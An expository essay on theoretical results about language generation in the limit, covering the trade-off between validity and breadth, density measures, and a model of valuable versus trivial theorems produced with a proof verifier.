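*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between a generator and an opponent. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. Both players have the same list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. The opponent secretly picks one and names its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string of its own.

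The generator succeeds "in the limit" if, from some point on, every output is a string that belongs to the secret language and that the opponent hasn't yet named. It may make any finite number of mistakes before then. It gets no feedback on whether an output was right, and it may never be able to determine that it has made its last mistake.

In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the player has to name the language itself. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for quite simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list of candidates.

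The two tasks differ because a generator can produce valid strings without knowing the whole language. Suppose each candidate language is a sequence of evenly spaced integers that continues upwards forever. Some have a lowest number, while others also continue downwards forever. Once the opponent has named 10 and 13, the generator can safely output 16, 19, 22 and so on. But however many numbers it sees, it can't rule out that the language contains lower ones.

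### Retreating to smaller languages

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method achieves validity by being cautious, as an invented example shows. Language 1 contains all the positive whole numbers. Language 2 contains 1, 2 and all multiples of 4. Language 3 contains 1, 2, 3 and all multiples of 8. Every language n from 2 onwards contains the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 2ⁿ.

After the opponent has named t strings, the generator takes the first t candidate languages on the list and discards any that lack a named string. Of the rest, it keeps each language that lies inside every remaining language before it. The languages it keeps are therefore nested, and it outputs the smallest unnamed string from the innermost one.

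Suppose the secret language is language 1, and the opponent simply counts upwards.

| Named so far | Innermost language | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All positive whole numbers | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 and multiples of 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 3 and multiples of 8 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 to 4 and multiples of 16 | 16 |

Every output is valid, but the generator only ever produces powers of two. Of the first million numbers, it will output 19.

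The method works because the true language eventually joins the nested languages and stays among them. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of the true language lacks one of its strings, and the opponent must eventually name that string, which rules the candidate out. The innermost language is then either the true language or a subset of it. The generator cannot determine which of the nested languages is the true one, so it chooses the innermost. If it had output 5 after seeing 1, 2 and 3, and language 3 had been the true one, it would have been wrong and would have received no correction.

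Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the early mistakes to hallucination and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether every valid generator must lose breadth.

### Three meanings of breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) define breadth strictly in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. A generator has breadth if, as examples accumulate, the probability that its set of possible outputs includes every valid unseen string approaches 1. They prove that when identification is impossible, no generator in a large class can have both breadth and validity. The class includes any model that writes one token at a time.

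The invented example shows why. Suppose the opponent names 1, 2 and 3, then only multiples of 8. Language 3 might be the true one, so a valid generator must eventually rule out every number outside it, including 5 and 6. Once it has, the opponent names all the numbers skipped so far, then continues as if a much later language on the list were the true one, and the generator must again rule out the numbers outside that language. If the opponent repeats this forever, it names every number, so the true language is language 1. But the generator has given up most of language 1 infinitely many times, so it never settles on full breadth. The same trick defeats any player who tries to identify the language.

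Kalavasis and colleagues draw their examples at random from the true language, instead of letting an opponent choose them, and still get the impossibility. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, takes up the same open question. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Charikar and Pabbaraju found a list of languages for which no generator can have breadth, which removed the restriction to a particular class of generators.

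*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), a follow-up by Kalavasis and colleagues, also covers approximate breadth, which allows the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings. Approximate breadth is still impossible for many lists, including the one in the example.

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei use a different definition in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They take all the strings the generator outputs over the whole run and measure what fraction of the true language's first N strings are among them as N grows. The fraction of whole numbers up to N that are powers of two shrinks towards zero, so the cautious generator scores zero.

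The method causes that score, and a small change fixes it in this case. Whenever the named numbers are exactly 1 to t, the generator could output t + 1, and otherwise follow the old rule. If the opponent counts upwards, the generator would output every number from 2 onwards. If one of the smaller languages were the true one, the generator would make only finitely many mistakes, because the opponent would soon have to skip a number.

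Other orders of naming need a cleverer method. Kleinberg and Wei found one that works for every list and every order, and in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) they showed that the highest fraction any method can guarantee is one half. The opponent can always name the smallest string that neither side has used, which leaves each side with about half.

| Meaning of breadth | Is it compatible with validity? |
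|---|---|
| Eventually, every valid unseen string is a possible output | Only for lists that meet Angluin's condition |
| The same, with finitely many strings missing | Only for lists that meet a weaker form of the condition |
| The outputs of the whole run cover a large fraction of the language | Always, up to one half |

Dana Angluin's condition makes identification possible. It requires every language on the list to have a finite set of telltale strings, and no candidate that is a proper subset of that language may contain the whole set. Language 1 in the example has no such set, because one of the later languages also contains any finite set of its numbers.

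The limit of one half excludes only strings that the opponent named first, so everything the generator misses is already in its examples. On this definition, avoiding errors doesn't force a system to be dull, provided that the examples eventually include everything.

The score also depends on the order in which the strings are listed. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that this order specifies which strings count as early or important. If the order puts the obvious strings first, a high density is weak evidence that the system produces the interesting ones.

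Tolerating errors does not automatically bring more breadth either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies generators that are allowed to keep making errors at a fixed rate. For every combination of error rate and density, it finds a list of languages that a generator can handle at those levels but not at stricter ones. It is still unknown when a generator can gain breadth by making more errors.

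### False, trivial and valuable

In all these results a string is either valid or invalid, so a great theorem counts the same as the sum of two 14-digit numbers. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as valid if a proof checker accepts it, and treats an unknown subset of the valid statements as valuable. An output can therefore be false, valuable, or trivial, meaning valid but worthless. To show how easy trivial statements are to produce, Li, Han and colleagues had a short script write a correct equation that involves the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

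The generator learns what is valuable only from the literature, which contains a fraction α of the valuable statements. It can also use a perfect verifier to check whether any given statement is valid.

Li and colleagues first prove that the verifier doesn't help identify which theorems are valuable. If two candidate sets of valuable theorems both lie within the same set of valid ones, the verifier gives the same answers whichever candidate is the true one, so only the literature can distinguish them. Achieving full breadth, in the strict sense of Kalavasis and colleagues, is as hard with a verifier as without one.

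With the verifier, a generator can meet a weaker goal, which is to produce every valid statement that isn't yet in the literature, including all the unrecorded valuable ones. For some lists of candidates, no generator can do this without a verifier. But these statements may also include an enormous number of trivial ones. The verifier turns the generator's unavoidable errors from false statements into trivial ones, without reducing their number.

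### Why trivia can be necessary

The paper's main theorem concerns two possible worlds that produce the same literature. In the version with α = 1/2, the valid statements are the whole numbers from 0 up, and the literature contains 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. In the narrow world, only these numbers are valuable. In the broad world, every even number is valuable, but the multiples of 4 never appear in the literature. Odd numbers are trivia in both worlds.

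The core of the proof is a dilemma for the generator, which receives the same literature in both worlds and so behaves identically in both. If it outputs only finitely many multiples of 4, it misses nearly all the unrecorded value in the broad world, but if it outputs infinitely many, it produces infinitely many trivia in the narrow world.

The rest of the proof calculates how much value the generator can cover, meaning the fraction of valuable statements that it outputs before the literature records them. Among the recorded numbers, the literature can race the generator just as Kleinberg and Wei's opponent does, so the generator gets at most half of them. For this family of problems, the theorem is as follows:

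- A generator that produces only finitely many trivia in every case can't guarantee coverage above α/2.
- Any generator that guarantees more must produce infinitely many trivia in at least one case.
- With infinitely many trivia allowed, coverage in the broad world can reach 1 − α/2, and no generator can guarantee more.

With α = 1/2, the two limits are 1/4 and 3/4. The difference is larger than it looks, because these figures exclude statements that the literature records first. A system at 3/4 misses only statements that are in the literature, so it loses nothing valuable, while a system at 1/4 misses essentially all of the half that the literature doesn't record.

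Li and colleagues also describe a generator that reaches the higher limit. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it takes a risk by outputting the smallest unused even number. In all other rounds, it safely outputs the smallest unused number of the kind the literature records.

| Round | The literature adds | The generator outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 (gamble) |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 (gamble) |
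| 5 | 22 | 26 |
| 9 | 50 | 8 (gamble) |
| 16 | 26 | 12 (gamble) |

In the narrow world, all the gambles are trivia. There are 1,000 of them in the first million rounds, or 0.1% of the output, and the percentage keeps falling. In the broad world, the same gambles are all valuable, and the generator produces no trivia.

Li and colleagues argue that a generator can find value the literature never records only if it also produces endless trivia. In their own example, however, the two never occur in the same world. The generator produces endless trivia only in the narrow world, where the literature eventually records everything of value anyway. The theorem is better understood as a result about searching without knowing whether there is anything to find. A generator that would find unrecorded value if it existed must also search forever if it doesn't.

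The low rate of trivia also requires a long wait. If the generator gambles only in the square-numbered rounds, it outputs its thousandth multiple of 4 in round one million. In a simulation with α = 1/3, Li and colleagues needed 45 million rounds to reach a coverage of 0.832 among the first 10,000 valuable statements, just short of the predicted 0.833. A generator that never gambled stayed at about 0.17.

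### How far does this apply to real systems?

Whether full breadth requires trivia depends on the choice of candidates. The exact limits hold for a family of candidates in which the literature contains precisely the statements that both candidates count as valuable. Li and colleagues also construct a family, based on a model of mathematics as compression, in which full breadth requires no trivia because the generator can identify the valuable set. For other families, they have a method that eventually outputs every unrecorded valuable statement while the rate of trivia tends to zero, but they don't know the best possible coverage in general.

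The difference between finitely and infinitely many trivia also doesn't directly apply to a real system, which will only ever produce a finite number of statements, so any number of trivia we could observe, including zero, is compatible with the theorem. Li and colleagues tell developers that an unending stream of trivia is the best possible design for a broad generator, not a defect. That is true in their model, but it doesn't excuse a system whose output is 99% trivial, because their own generator needs only a vanishing percentage of its output to be trivia.

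The earlier impossibility results concern the worst case over a list of languages, with unlimited time and computing power, so they don't show that a particular model must be dull either. A real model may both repeat itself and make mistakes, in which case the theory doesn't rule out reducing both.

### What would relax the assumptions?

Feedback would make the biggest difference. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and full breadth are compatible for every list of languages if the generator also receives negative examples, strings labelled as invalid. In the two-world example, one reliable answer to whether 4 is valuable would show which world is the true one. Longer lists can require more answers. With the languages in the first example, no finite number of answers could confirm that language 1 is the true one, because some smaller language would always fit those answers too.

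Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. But their negative examples are never mislabelled and eventually include every invalid string, while real ratings are few, partly a matter of taste and possibly biased towards familiar text. The proof checker in *Flood and Harvest* is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't identify which valid statements are worthless, and the generator needs that information.

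When people choose the problems, the generator doesn't have to select what is worth stating. If a mathematician asks for a proof of a conjecture, a correct proof is probably worth having, and the system doesn't need to produce trivia to find a valuable question. The drawback is that the system then answers only the questions people thought to ask.

A measure of value learned only from the literature helps less than one might expect. The generator in the theorem may already use any rule, including a model of mathematical taste, to choose its output from what it has read. In the two-world example, the literature contains no information about whether 4 is valuable, so training on it would not help.

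Real mathematics is probably more favourable than that. The properties Gangloff found in prominent theorems were much the same from one subfield to another, so the recorded theorems are some guide to the unrecorded ones. A system could use such patterns to try the most promising statements first, which should reduce the number of trivial results and produce each valuable one sooner. But it would still undervalue the kinds of theorem that the literature has overlooked. To correct this, mathematicians would have to judge some of the system's new theorems, including ones it had rated as dull.
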